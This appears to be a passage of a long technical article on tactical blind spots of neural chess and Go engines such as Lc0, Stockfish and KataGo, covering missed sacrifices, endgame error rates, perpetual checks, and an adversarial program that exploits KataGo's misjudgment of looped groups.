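Stockfish found the mate after searching nearly 1.9 billion positions in 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. In the original version of the puzzle, Nf6+ was still not among its five best moves after 77 seconds. Maharaj and colleagues explain the delay by noting that Stockfish saves time by searching moves late in its list less deeply, and that the bishop check probably comes late because it loses a knight.

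With Nf6+ already on the board, Stockfish needed about 500 million positions to find the mate, some 90 times as many as Lc0, but it would have found it sooner. At the speeds the engines reached in a March 2021 tournament, 150 million positions a second for Stockfish and 140,000 for Lc0, Stockfish would have needed about 3 seconds and Lc0 about 39. By the same measure, Lc0's failed search of 60 million playouts used 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish's successful search.

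### Game 49 of the TCEC Season 20 final

In January 2021 Lc0 had Black against Stockfish in the Season 20 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a long-running competition in which engines play on powerful hardware. Lc0 reached a slightly worse but defensible position, then played 78...Kh8. In *Anatomy of a blunder*, Sadler (2021) reconstructed what followed by running Lc0 at home and comparing its output with the tournament's records.

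Stockfish rated 78...Rf4 above the king move, which raised its estimate of White's advantage from about half a pawn to nearly a full pawn. The game continued 79.Bd3 Bb5 80.Bc2, and Black then played the losing move, 80...Bd7. White replied with a knight sacrifice, 81.Nf5. If Black takes the knight, White pushes a pawn to g6 and threatens to capture on h7 with the rook, which wins the black queen.

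Lc0 had calculated the reply 81...gxf5 82.g6 f4 83.Qg2 Rfg8, which pins the pawn on g6 against White's queen, but it had missed 84.Qg5, which sacrifices the queen. If Black takes it, White's rooks give mate on h7 two moves later, and if Black doesn't, White takes the black queen and mates on the same square. Lc0 had evidently found the problem by the time it reached this position in the game, because it played 83...Rff7 instead, but it was too late, and Stockfish won some 40 moves later.

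At home, Sadler let Lc0 analyse the position before 78...Kh8 for an hour and a half. Of 64.2 million playouts, 98.9% went to Kh8 and about 0.1% to Rf4. White's actual reply, 79.Bd3, was only 14th on the list of expected moves, so even this long search had hardly examined the line that occurred. As with ladders that start two moves into a variation, very few of the many playouts at the root reached the critical position.

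Lc0 then moved quickly, spending 34 seconds and 2.3 million playouts on 79...Bb5, and 10 seconds and 1.8 million playouts on 80...Bd7. Sadler's copy needed 8.4 million playouts to find 81.Nf5, a search that would have taken the tournament machine less than a minute. After 16,000 playouts, Sadler's copy had considered 81.Nf5 but rejected it because of the defence 83...Rfg8. The queen move that refutes this defence comes only on the seventh half-move of the line.

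In Sadler's experience, strong networks are most likely to miss queen sacrifices that win nothing back immediately. Giving away a queen is nearly always bad, so the policy gives it a low prior. A programmer can make a conventional engine search deeper when a king is under attack, but Lc0 has to learn such exceptions from its games.

The reconstruction used a different version of Lc0 and slower hardware, so its playout counts may not match the tournament engine's. Still, Lc0 probably needed only a few times more search to avoid this error, and better use of the clock might have prevented it.

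### A missed mate in five and a disputed capture

The other example from Zhou and Riis was harder for Lc0. In a position from a game between Stockfish 12 and Lc0, White has a forced mate in five beginning with Rc2, but Lc0 had not found it after more than a million playouts. The network, number 611246 from Lc0's T60 training run, has 30 convolutional blocks. It gave Rc2 a prior of 16.5% and the check Ra5+ a prior of 35.9%.

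The first-move priors don't support Zhou and Riis's description of the policy as blind to the decisive move. The value output rated the two rook moves almost equally, at 0.29 and 0.27. Even if Rc2 had been rated 0.3 worse throughout the search, the formula from the first section would have given it about 800 of a million playouts. With a difference of only 0.02, it should have received many more. The search probably went wrong at a later move with a much lower prior, but the paper gives priors only for the first move.

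They add that a conventional alpha-beta engine would typically find such a mate almost instantly. That is plausible for a mate in five, but they don't report running Stockfish on this position.

It can be hard to tell whether an error is tactical. In *LCZero blunder*, Zulli posted a TCEC game from January 2019 in which Lc0, with network 32194, captured a pawn with 33...Qxf4. Stockfish replied 34.Ne6, which attacks Black's queen and opens a line from White's queen to a black rook. White wins the rook for the knight.

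One forum member called this a simple tactic that any alpha-beta engine would see. Stockfish ranked the capture 14th among Black's moves. Another member disagreed and ran AnMon 5.75, an older alpha-beta engine of about grandmaster strength. It found the same sequence but still evaluated it as a draw by repetition after more than 23 minutes. On this view, the hard part is judging the final position, where White has a rook against a knight and two pawns, and the mistake would be an error of evaluation rather than a tactical blind spot in the sense used here. A third member reported that Lc0 with network 11248 avoids the capture, but gave no search budget.

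### Error rates in endgames with known answers

Endgame tablebases list the result under perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer. Researchers can use them to check each of Lc0's moves in these positions exactly and measure how often it goes wrong, which a handful of examples cannot show.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Lc0 0.27 on all nontrivial positions with three or four pieces, kings included. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win counted as correct. Their main network, number 608927, was the strongest of the T60 run up to May 2021. The table shows its mistakes in the four-piece endings, where each side has a king and the piece named.

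| Ending | Positions | Mistakes by the policy | Mistakes with 400 playouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 (0.15%) | 36 |
| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 (0.25%) | 46 |
| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 252 (0.01%) | 0 |
| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 (0.44%) | 423 |
| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 (0.14%) | 13 |
| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 (0.24%) | 196 |

Overall, the strong network's policy erred in about one position in 430 without search, and the engine erred in about one in 29,000 with 400 playouts. With search, it made no mistakes in the three-piece positions. A much weaker network from early in the training run erred in 10% of the four-piece positions without search and in 0.8% with 400 playouts. The strong network without search therefore erred less often than the weak one with search.

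Longer searches usually reduced errors further. In the pawn endings, raising the search from 400 to 1,600 playouts cut the error rate from 0.010% to 0.0015% in won positions and from 0.006% to 0.0003% in drawn ones.

Haque and colleagues found that mistakes varied with "decision depth", which is the number of half-moves to mate in a won position and the longest path to mate after a losing move in a drawn one. In queen against rook, the policy erred more often at depths with few positions, which fits the idea that networks are least reliable on positions they rarely encounter. With search, mistakes remained only at greater depths. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a talk by Haque, Husna and colleagues on the same project, reports that even a small search removed every error at depths below 35 half-moves.

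### Four ways to go wrong

The Alberta researchers also traced individual mistakes through the search. The table gives four of their examples, with the correct move first in each pair.

| Correct and wrong move | Priors | Values | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qg1, Qa1 | 9.7%, 10.7% | 0.35, 0.01 | Correct after a few playouts |
| Kd3, Kc3 | 28.4%, 32.3% | 0.85, 0.91 | Wrong until about 12,000 playouts |
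| Kb5, Kd6 | 7.3%, 7.0% | 0.27, 0.28 | Wrong at first, then correct |
| d4, Kb3 | 35.6%, 34.8% | 0.11, 0.15 | Wrong until about 2,700 playouts |

In the Qg1 example, the policy gives the wrong move a slightly higher probability, but the value output is clearly higher for the right move, and the search corrects the error at once. In the Kd3 example, both outputs favour the wrong move. The value output is 0.91 for a drawn position, and the search takes 12,000 playouts to correct the error.

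In the last two rows, the policy alone would have played the correct move, but a short search chose the wrong one. The value output rated the wrong move slightly higher, so the search gave it more playouts. In the d4 example, the average value of the correct move jumped after about 2,200 playouts, when the tree was deep enough to confirm the win. Lc0 switched to d4 about 500 playouts later.

Wrong values misdirect the search in these examples just as they do in positions with spectacular sacrifices. The four-piece positions are far simpler than Plaskett's puzzle, so the low error rates on them are weak evidence of how Lc0 handles forced lines with many pieces on the board. In tournaments Lc0 can consult tablebases, so such mistakes need not lose it any games.

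### Stockfish in the same endings

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller repeated the test with Lc0 0.29 and Stockfish 15.1, and added a 1% sample of six five-piece endings. They first compared the engines without search. Stockfish has no policy output, so its "raw policy" in this study is presumably the move its evaluation prefers.

Lc0 made mistakes in 1.32% of the won positions and 1.07% of the drawn ones, compared with 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish. These are averages, and the rates differ greatly between endings.

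| Ending | Correct result | Stockfish 15.1 | Lc0 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v rook | Draw | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Rook v rook | Win | 1.63% | 0.23% |
| Rook v pawn | Win | 3.56% | 1.17% |
| Queen v pawn | Win | 0.46% | 0.82% |
| Bishop and knight v pawn | Draw | 7.5% | 3.55% |
| Queen and rook v pawn | Win | 0.26% | 1.14% |
| Queen and rook v pawn | Draw | 0.54% | 3.44% |

Lc0 did better in most four-piece endings and Stockfish in most five-piece ones. In queen and rook against pawn, 87% of Stockfish's failures to win came in positions where White was attacking the lone pawn. People rarely miss the chance to take it, which leaves Black with only a king. Lc0 made more than four times as many mistakes in the same won positions, but only about half of those mistakes came when White was attacking the pawn.

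When Sadmine and colleagues let Lc0 and Stockfish search 400 nodes per move, both engines improved greatly and Lc0 stayed ahead in all four sets of endgame positions tested. This is weak evidence that Lc0 plays these endings better, because the researchers chose the sets where the engines had differed most without search, and Lc0 had been ahead in all four. Giving both engines the same number of nodes also handicaps Stockfish, which searches much faster.

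The researchers also tried to match the engines at a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's strength setting offered. Stockfish is hundreds of points better at full strength, and limiting it may have caused some of its mistakes.

Lc0's error rates were higher here than in the earlier study, even though the program was newer. In queen against rook, its policy made mistakes in about 1% of positions, up from 0.25%. The most likely reason is a weaker network, but Sadmine and colleagues don't identify the network they used.

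### Harder puzzles and newer networks

The nearest large comparison on difficult tactics with many pieces uses DeepMind's AlphaZero. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested it and two versions of Stockfish on several sets of puzzles. They gave AlphaZero 100 million playouts per position and Stockfish 20 minutes on 16 processor threads, which they considered equivalent.

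| Puzzle set | Stockfish 8 | Stockfish 15 | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 hard Lichess puzzles | 99.7% | 99.9% | 93.7% |
| 200 puzzles collected by computer-chess enthusiasts | 73.9% | 87.6% | 66.0% |
| 15 multi-step puzzles chosen to defeat engines | 46.7% | 51.3% | 30.0% |

Stockfish has an advantage on the Lichess puzzles because Lichess used it to verify their solutions. The enthusiasts' collection is a more convincing test, and even Stockfish 8, the version AlphaZero beat in 2017, solved more of it than AlphaZero did. So an engine can win matches and still be worse at solving hard tactics. In a companion experiment, Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of ten AlphaZero players to play differently from one another. The team solved 84% of the enthusiasts' puzzles when a puzzle counted as solved if any player solved it. Many of the misses were therefore specific to particular players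 and not to the method as a whole.

Lc0 has changed a great deal since most of these tests. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares a transformer network for Lc0 with a convolutional one of about the same size that Lc0 had used in tournaments. Without search, the transformer solved 93.5% of 10,000 puzzles and the convolutional network 82.1%. When the program instead looked one half-move ahead and chose the move leading to the position with the best value, the rates rose to 97.2% and 92.5%, eliminating more than half of each network's failures.

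In matches with full search, the transformer added more than 100 rating points. Lc0 versions with such networks beat Stockfish in the final of the knockout tournament TCEC Cup 11 and also won TCEC Swiss 6 and Swiss 7, which each had about 40 entrants.

No one knows how much the better networks help with very long sacrificial lines. Monroe and colleagues note that scores on their puzzle set are approaching the maximum, so the set can no longer distinguish well between strong networks. Nobody seems to have published a new test of a current Lc0 network on either Plaskett's puzzle or the position that Sadler analysed.

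### Forced wins that Stockfish misses

Stockfish also has tactical failures. Zahavy and colleagues include a mate in five among variations on a blocked position by the physicist Roger Penrose. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against a single white bishop, but the queen and rooks are jammed around their own king. White wins by pushing a pawn to d6. A web version of Stockfish, which runs below full strength, evaluated the position as winning for Black until the pawn move was played. Zahavy and colleagues do not report how Lc0 evaluates the position.

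Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, used reinforcement learning to produce positions in which Stockfish often needs a long search to find the best line. They suspect this is because the positions have many pieces, which gives Stockfish many variations to search. A selective search like Lc0's might find some of these solutions sooner if its policy ranks the right moves highly.

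## Perpetual check and draws by repetition

A forced sequence can end in a draw as well as a win. Under the rule of threefold repetition, either player can claim a draw if the same chess position occurs three times in a game, with the same side to move and the same rights to castle and capture en passant (a special pawn capture). The three occurrences can be many moves apart. The rule matters most in perpetual check, where one side keeps giving check and the other can never escape. A player who would otherwise lose can sometimes draw by perpetual check.

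The small chess engine *blunders-engine 0.1.0* (Docs.rs) includes the position below as a test of its code for draws. Capital letters are White's pieces, lowercase letters are Black's, and Black is to move.

```
8  k . . . . . . .
7  . p . . Q P . .
6  . . . . P P . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . P . . . . . q
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . . P .
1  . R R N . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White is ahead by two rooks, a knight and four pawns. Black plays 1...Qe1+, and White's only legal move is 2.Kh2. After 2...Qh4+, the only legal move is 3.Kg1, which restores the original position. Repeating these moves restores it a second time, and the game is a draw.

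### A winning evaluation on every move of the cycle

The side with a lead this large nearly always wins, so a network that learned its values from the results of games may put White close to +1 here. Searching further along the line does not correct the error until the search reaches the repetition. In a long mating attack, the positions near the end are easier to judge than those at the start, so a search that gets most of the way there receives better evaluations. In a perpetual check, the material never changes, and the position after the tenth check is no easier to judge than the one after the first.

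An engine must foresee when a perpetual check is available and know when a position has occurred before. The current board contains all the information needed to foresee a perpetual check, and a network could in principle learn to recognise common cases, such as a bare king facing a queen. But no network can work out from the current board alone whether a position has occurred before.

### How slowly the average falls

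Lc0 computes its value as the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss, as Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* explains, so a certain draw is worth 0. Suppose White can either win a rook with a capture that allows a perpetual check, or play a calm move worth 0.3. The search looks at the capture first, and 100 playouts return +0.9 on average. Then it reaches the repetition, and every later playout returns 0. After m of these, the average is

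90 / (100 + m)

This falls below 0.3 only when m is greater than 200. Even then, Lc0 would play the capture, because it chooses the move with the most playouts and the capture has 300. The calm move needs about 300 to catch up, so the correction takes about 600 playouts in total, ignoring the bonus in the PUCT rule. This total grows in proportion to the number of playouts the capture receives before the search finds the repetition. If the capture had received 10,000, the correction would take about 60,000.

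Black's side of the same search adjusts much faster. Suppose the network evaluates every black move at −0.9 for Black, and the search tries 1...Qe1+ in the position above. The first three playouts add the positions after 1...Qe1+, 2.Kh2 and 2...Qh4+, each worth −0.9. The fourth reaches the repetition and returns 0, which raises the average for the check to −0.675, well above the alternatives. The search therefore keeps following the checks, and after ten playouts the average is −0.27. This calculation assumes that the policy gives both queen checks a high prior. If it does, the search finds Black's best defence within a few playouts but may need hundreds to reject the White capture that allowed it.

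This also shows why a simple perpetual check is much easier for the search than a ladder. The cycle takes four half-moves, compared with 42 moves for the broken ladder that xela tested, and White's replies are forced. The draws also take little time to evaluate, because Lc0 scores a finished game without running the network.

Lc0 can sometimes replace an average with an exact result. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, a position counts as drawn once the search has shown that every move from it leads to a draw or to being mated. The documentation does not specify whether a repeated position inside the tree can start such a proof. If it can, the position after 2...Qh4+ counts as drawn, because White's only move repeats the position. But one half-move earlier, Black has many moves besides the check, and one of them might be better than a draw, so the search cannot settle that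 position until it has resolved them all. Until then, it still relies on averages for that position and those leading to it.

Perpetual checks are harder to find when the king has several escape squares, or when the attacker must first give up a piece or play a quiet move. The search then has to build a longer line while the network keeps evaluating the attacker's position as losing, much as with the sacrifices that Lc0 has missed.

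### What Lc0 knows about earlier positions

Lc0's classical input consists of 112 grids of 8 by 8 squares, whose layout is shown in lczerolens, a software library for studying Lc0's networks. The first 104 describe the current position and the seven before it, with 13 grids per position. Twelve of the 13 mark the pieces, one grid for each type and colour. The 13th is all ones if the position had occurred earlier in the game, and all zeros otherwise. The remaining eight grids hold castling rights, the side to move and similar information. Since version 0.32, Lc0 has also supported other input formats.

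In a 2018 forum thread, Jerry Vaughan asked how eight positions could be enough to detect threefold repetition when the three occurrences may lie far apart. Chris Whittington replied that repetitions are a task for the search. The thirteenth grid partly solves the problem Vaughan raised, since it marks a repetition even if the earlier occurrence lies outside the eight positions. But it only marks positions already reached. If the next move would repeat a position from twenty moves ago, the network's input doesn't show this, and the search has to try the move to detect it.

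In *How Leela uses history planes*, Cooke (2018) began the thread with an experiment that shows how much the history can change the network's output. In the test position, Black can pin White's queen against the king by moving a bishop to b4. The policy gave this move a prior of 19.3% when it received the preceding moves and 0.31% when it received only the board. Cooke suspected that the network was responding to Black's last move, which put a knight where it protects the bishop. With 2,000 playouts and no history, Lc0 had allowed the pin, but with history it castled and kept its queen.

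Cooke's example matters for testing Lc0 on repetitions, although it does not involve one. A fair test has to load the whole game, because setting up a position without the moves that led to it removes any record of earlier occurrences and can also change the priors.

### A second occurrence counts as a draw

The rules of chess require a position to occur three times for a draw by repetition, but Lc0's search normally scores it as a draw the second time it appears in a line. NewReleases' *github LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.26.2-rc1*, a copy of the release notes, lists this as a new feature of that version, meant to let the search explore more promising lines. In the queen-check example, this scoring shortens the distance to the draw from eight half-moves to four.

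An engine can score a position as a draw the second time it occurs in the search because, if both sides chose their best moves the first time, they have no reason to choose differently now, and the line will keep repeating. This doesn't hold if the first occurrence was in the game rather than the search, since the players may have made mistakes in between and could now play something better. When the first occurrence is played on the board and drops out of the search tree, Lc0 therefore takes back the playouts it had scored as draws.

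Other chess programs do much the same. In ericlangedijk's forum thread *draws*, H. G. Muller explains that an engine would normally score a move that returns to an earlier position as a draw instead of searching it, and that this should be enough to recognise perpetual checks. In the position under discussion, however, the defender could avoid a repetition for many moves, so the rule, though correct, was no help until the search reached one.

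Version 0.26.2 left the shortcut off in self-play. The search there presumably scored a position's second occurrence with the network's own value and called a draw only at the third. This would give the network practice in judging positions that have already occurred once, although nobody seems to have measured how well it learned this.

An engine can save computation by storing a position once, even when different orders of moves lead to it. Repetitions complicate this, because whether a position is a repetition depends on the path to it. The forum thread *Move repetitions in tree search + transpositions* discusses this problem for a proposed change to Lc0. One reply suggested searching on from a position only along the shortest path to it, and adjusting the score separately for any path that contains a repetition. A milder form of the problem already exists under Lc0's default settings,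 because the search may reuse a position's stored network evaluation even if the earlier moves were different.

### Networks that see only the current position

Some chess networks receive no game history. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict Stockfish's evaluations from the current position alone. Without search, their largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people. Its input includes castling rights and move counters but not earlier positions, and the paper lists "blindness to threefold repetition" among its weaknesses.

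As a remedy, Ruoss and colleagues check whether any of the network's possible next moves would complete a threefold repetition, and if so, set that move's winning chances to 50%. A network in a winning position will then usually choose a different move. They acknowledge that their program still cannot plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

The queen-check position shows this limit. If the network plays White, it has only one legal move at each turn, so lowering that move's score changes nothing. It had to detect the danger before it allowed the first check. If the network plays Black, the remedy does not help it find the draw either, because White makes the move that completes the third occurrence, so something else must lead the network to choose the checks.

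Search alone does not solve the problem. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) describes SOLIS, an engine that turns each position into a list of numbers and prefers moves that shift the list in the direction typical of won positions. At its usual settings, it searches five half-moves ahead with three candidate moves at each step, or at most 364 positions, and plays at a rating above 2500. Five half-moves are enough to go once round the cycle in the example, but SOLIS ignores the history of the game, so it rates a repeated position as highly as it did the first time.

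In one game that Hamara and colleagues print, SOLIS had a won endgame against Stockfish limited to a rating of 2200 but let it end in a draw by repetition. They warn that an opponent could bring about such draws deliberately, for instance with perpetual checks. They do not describe this game as a perpetual check, so it illustrates only the blindness to repetition.

Repetitions are also more likely because both programs count a mate in one and a mate in twenty as certain wins, so they cannot distinguish a quick win from a slow one. In another of the printed games, SOLIS had a rook against a few pawns and moved its rook and king back and forth until the game was drawn. Ruoss and colleagues avoid this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the network's top five moves all look almost certain to win.

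Very short searches fail in the same way. A post on Lichess, *Common bugs of Lichess bots*, calls threefold repetition the most common and critical bug of the site's weaker programs. Its examples are two versions of Maia, a network trained to imitate human players, one using a single playout and the other ten. Both failed to convert winning positions.

These cases are poor evidence about Lc0 at normal settings, because it receives the game history that the Ruoss et al. and SOLIS networks lack, its search checks for repetitions, and it usually runs far more than ten playouts.

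### Andrew Tang's draws in 2018

The clearest perpetual checks by a human player against Lc0 come from Andrew Tang's match. Two games ended in perpetual check, on moves 33 and 37 according to Lichess, and a third ended by threefold repetition on move 42. In all three, each side had 15 seconds for the whole game, so Lc0 had less than half a second per move on average. It ran an early network, number 125, on a single GTX 1060 graphics card. The match also took place before Lc0's search began to count the second occurrence of a position as a draw.

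All this would have made it harder for Lc0 to anticipate a perpetual check. However, the match report gives neither Lc0's evaluations nor the material on the board, so it isn't clear that Lc0 was winning in any of the three games. If it was losing, a perpetual check was a good result. Even if it did turn wins into draws, the games would show a weakness of a young network playing with very little time, like the queen blunder in the game that Tang won.

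### Perpetual checks in engine finals

Lc0 had much better hardware and far more time in the TCEC finals. *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal* and Sadler's *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* describe six games between Lc0 and Stockfish in which a perpetual check, or the threat of one, helped bring about the draw.

| Season and game | Lc0's position | Stockfish's defence |
|---|---|---|
| 19, game 1 | A rook ahead | Queen checks from move 27 |
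| 20, game 2 | Had captured a rook in the corner | Sacrificed another piece to force perpetual check |
| 20, game 4 | Had a queen against several lesser pieces | Was about to give perpetual check with two knights |
| 20, game 10 | Was pressing for a win | Gave up a rook for a lesser piece and gained chances of perpetual check |
| 20, Wing Gambit | Had broken through Black's defence | Queen checks |
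| 20, game 47 | Rated its own side as better | Queen checks that Lc0's rook kept blocking |

The first game contains a more complicated chase than the queen-check example. Stockfish had given up a knight and then a rook for a bishop, and had only its queen in play. Lc0's king shuttled between g2 and f2, then left the cycle with 32.Kf1 before any position had occurred three times. The king ran as far as d2, where Stockfish interrupted its checks with a quiet rook move, and the game was drawn a move later. According to the match report, both engines had calculated in advance that Black did not need to retreat, although the search might overlook the draw in this sort of line.

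Stockfish gave or threatened the checks in all six games. Lc0 may tend to underestimate perpetual checks and allow them too readily, or Stockfish may have defended well and left Lc0 with nothing better than a draw. Neither report says that Lc0 overlooked a perpetual check in any of these games. The six games are also not a fair sample, since the two finals produced 151 draws in 200 games and the reports discuss only the interesting ones.

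With tournament time, however, Lc0 can judge positions that lead to a repetition well, even when it is far behind in material. In game 9 of the Season 19 final, it played White in a King's Gambit and sacrificed two pieces. At one point Stockfish rated White's position as 1.55 pawns worse, while Lc0 rated it as only 0.11 worse. Stockfish had misjudged a knight move in its main line. Several variations after that move end in a repetition, including one in which a white rook checks the king back and forth. Shortly afterwards Stockfish's evaluation also moved to near equality, and the game ended in a draw.

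The evidence for a lasting blind spot is therefore weak. None of these tournament reports and forum threads contains a case in which Lc0, with ample search, missed a perpetual check that people would find. That is far from proof that no such case exists, because players may have reported some elsewhere, such as in the project's bug tracker. There is also no perpetual-check equivalent of the ladder tests by xela or by Tian and colleagues.

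A similar test for perpetual check would be easy to set up. A tester could take games that ended in perpetual check, go back a few moves to the decision that allowed it, and record how many playouts Lc0 needs before its evaluation approaches zero. TCEC's records would be a good source to start with, since they include both engines' evaluations during the games. If Lc0's evaluation stayed high until the checks began and then dropped suddenly, it had probably missed the draw.

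## Large groups and loops that engines misjudge even with deep search

Ladders and perpetual checks are hard for a search because the result appears only at the end of the sequence of moves. In Go, engines also misjudge some large groups of stones whose fate a person can work out mostly by counting what is already on the board.

### Counting the liberties of a large group

A person counts a group's liberties by following its outline and counting each adjacent empty point once. A convolutional network has to build the total from partial counts passed from stone to stone. This works for small groups but leads to errors in large ones, especially those with arms in many directions.

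Wang and colleagues, again drawing mostly on conversations with Wu, report that engines occasionally fail to see that a very large group can be captured on the next move, in positions that an intermediate player would judge correctly. They give no error rates. Leela Zero is vulnerable to this mistake because its developers kept Go knowledge, including liberty counts, out of its input.

In KataGo, conventional code marks every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties and passes the marks to the network. Errors over liberty shortages then disappeared, as far as Wu could tell. The marks did little for ladders, where the groups are still small when the engine has to decide, and KataGo has a separate input for them. Groups with four or more liberties get no mark, so the network still has to estimate how safe they are without a liberty count.

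### A program trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues found a more serious weakness by training a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. Its search chose its own moves in the usual way but drew KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy. The attacker therefore had to run KataGo's network on positions of its choice, but did not need to see the weights.

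The attacker started with random weights and first trained against early, weak KataGo networks playing without search. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers gave it a stronger opponent, ending with the best network of mid-2022 at up to 131,072 playouts a move. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The first attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing when the formal scoring rules favoured the attacker. This worked only against KataGo with little or no search, and the researchers blocked it with a simple rule about when KataGo may pass. They then trained the second attacker against the patched engine.

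After about 40% of its training, the second attacker was exploiting liberty shortages to beat KataGo when KataGo played without search. It led KataGo to build a large group with few liberties. KataGo often then filled one of its last two liberties to connect two groups, and the attacker captured both. KataGo's liberty input did not prevent this, perhaps because it describes the groups already on the board rather than the group a move would create. With 4,096 playouts, KataGo still won nearly every game.

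The attacker then turned to loops, which also work against deep search. The sketch below shows the idea, with KataGo's black stones as X and the attacker's white stones as O.

```
.  O  O  .  O  O  O  .
O  X  X  X  X  X  X  O
O  X  O  O  O  O  X  .
.  X  O  .  .  O  X  O
O  X  O  O  O  O  X  O
O  X  X  X  X  X  X  O
.  O  O  O  .  O  .  .
```

The 18 black stones form a closed loop around a white group, and more white stones surround the loop. The loop has five liberties, all on the outside. If Black keeps playing elsewhere, White fills them one by one and captures the loop. Black can prevent this by capturing the white stones inside, which have only two liberties.

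In the attacker's games, KataGo builds such a loop while taking a large lead on the rest of the board. It typically estimates its winning chances at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, it could have saved the loop until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found.

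The attacker used 600 playouts a move in all the games below.

| KataGo's playouts per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million playouts take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer.

The attacker is otherwise a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it as both Black and White. On KGS, a public Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

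### A short line that search still misses

To see how much search helps, a Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 playouts and found the last position in each where it could still have won. When KataGo analysed these positions again with more playouts, it preferred a correct move in two of the ten after 5,000 playouts, five after 50,000 and eight after 500,000.

These games came from an older version of the attacker, which had trained only against opponents with up to 256 playouts. The final version set harder traps. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games it had won against KataGo at a million playouts, and gave KataGo a billion playouts on each. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

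The lines are much shorter than xela's 42-move broken ladder. In 25 games that KataGo lost with the smaller budget, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In 25 games it lost with ten million playouts, the average was 8.4 moves, so the attacker had apparently learned to set traps slightly further ahead.

In six of the games with the smaller budget, the distance was only three moves. KataGo found a correct move in five of these positions within 500,000 playouts. In the sixth, it still chose a wrong move after a million playouts but found a correct one after 2.5 million.

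A search can easily read three moves ahead, but the network evaluates the loop as safe at every step, so neither attacking nor defending it appears worthwhile. KataGo also evaluates its own position as far ahead, so most moves look about equally good, and a saving move with a tiny prior would get few playouts. This would explain why such a short line needs so many playouts, though Wang and colleagues don't report the priors. In a ladder, by contrast, the network may evaluate the final position correctly, and the difficulty is reaching it in the search.

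Wang and colleagues also built a position that is more like a ladder in this respect. Black has several separate groups and wins by connecting them all, then capturing a large white group. Whenever White plays between two of the black groups, Black only has to connect them immediately. The plan is simple, but it takes many moves, and a single mistake loses the game. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time.

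### A person learns the method

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the attack by studying the program's games. Without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot on KGS. Pelrine also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 playouts a move.

A 2023 forum post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, describes a way to beat Go engines. The player makes a small group inside the engine's territory, with barely enough space to live, and lets the engine surround it. The player then loosely encircles the surrounding stones and starts to take their liberties. The engine usually plays elsewhere, often with the slack moves typical of an engine that rates its position as far ahead. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go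 AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, report that other players have used the method to beat the Go programs Sai and Fine Art.

The attacking program won less often against engines it had not trained against, taking 8 of 132 games from Leela Zero at 40,000 playouts a move and 5 of 142 from ELF OpenGo at 80,000. Its search still modelled the opponent as KataGo, so it often predicted their moves wrongly. But Wu found that Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo (another replication of AlphaZero) all badly misjudged loops in test positions. The low win rates therefore probably reflect the attacker's difficulty in steering unfamiliar engines into a loop rather than a better understanding of loops by those engines.

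### Counting round the loop more than once

Wu explained the error in the discussion below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. A convolutional network could count a group's liberties by passing messages from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own liberties to the count it receives. This works if the group is shaped like a line or a tree, because the messages start at its tips and count each liberty once.

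A loop has no tips, so counts passed along it can keep circulating. Suppose that each layer in the sketch above passes the counts on by one stone. After 18 steps, the clockwise and anticlockwise counts have each gone all the way round and included all five liberties, so their sum at any stone is ten. After 36 steps the sum is 20. The network would then treat a group with five liberties as if it had 20 and could not be in danger. A 40-block network has more than enough layers for this.

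To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already included. Wu compares the error to a common programming mistake, in which code that explores connected points doesn't mark the ones it has visited, so it works on trees but fails on loops. Self-play also rarely rewards learning the more complicated method, because by Wu's estimate fewer than 0.1% of games contain large loops that are not already safe for other reasons. Small loops, such as the ring of stones around a one-point eye, are very common, and a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape.

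The post expressed doubt that this was the full explanation, since KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on its inside. Wu replied that those problems contain no large loop. In many of the attacker's positions, the error disappears if one breaks the loop but keeps the inner group surrounded, and it doesn't matter whether the liberties are inside or outside. This is good evidence that the loop causes the error. It is weaker evidence for double counting, because another calculation could also fail on loops. Wu was more than 70% confident that the explanation is broadly right.

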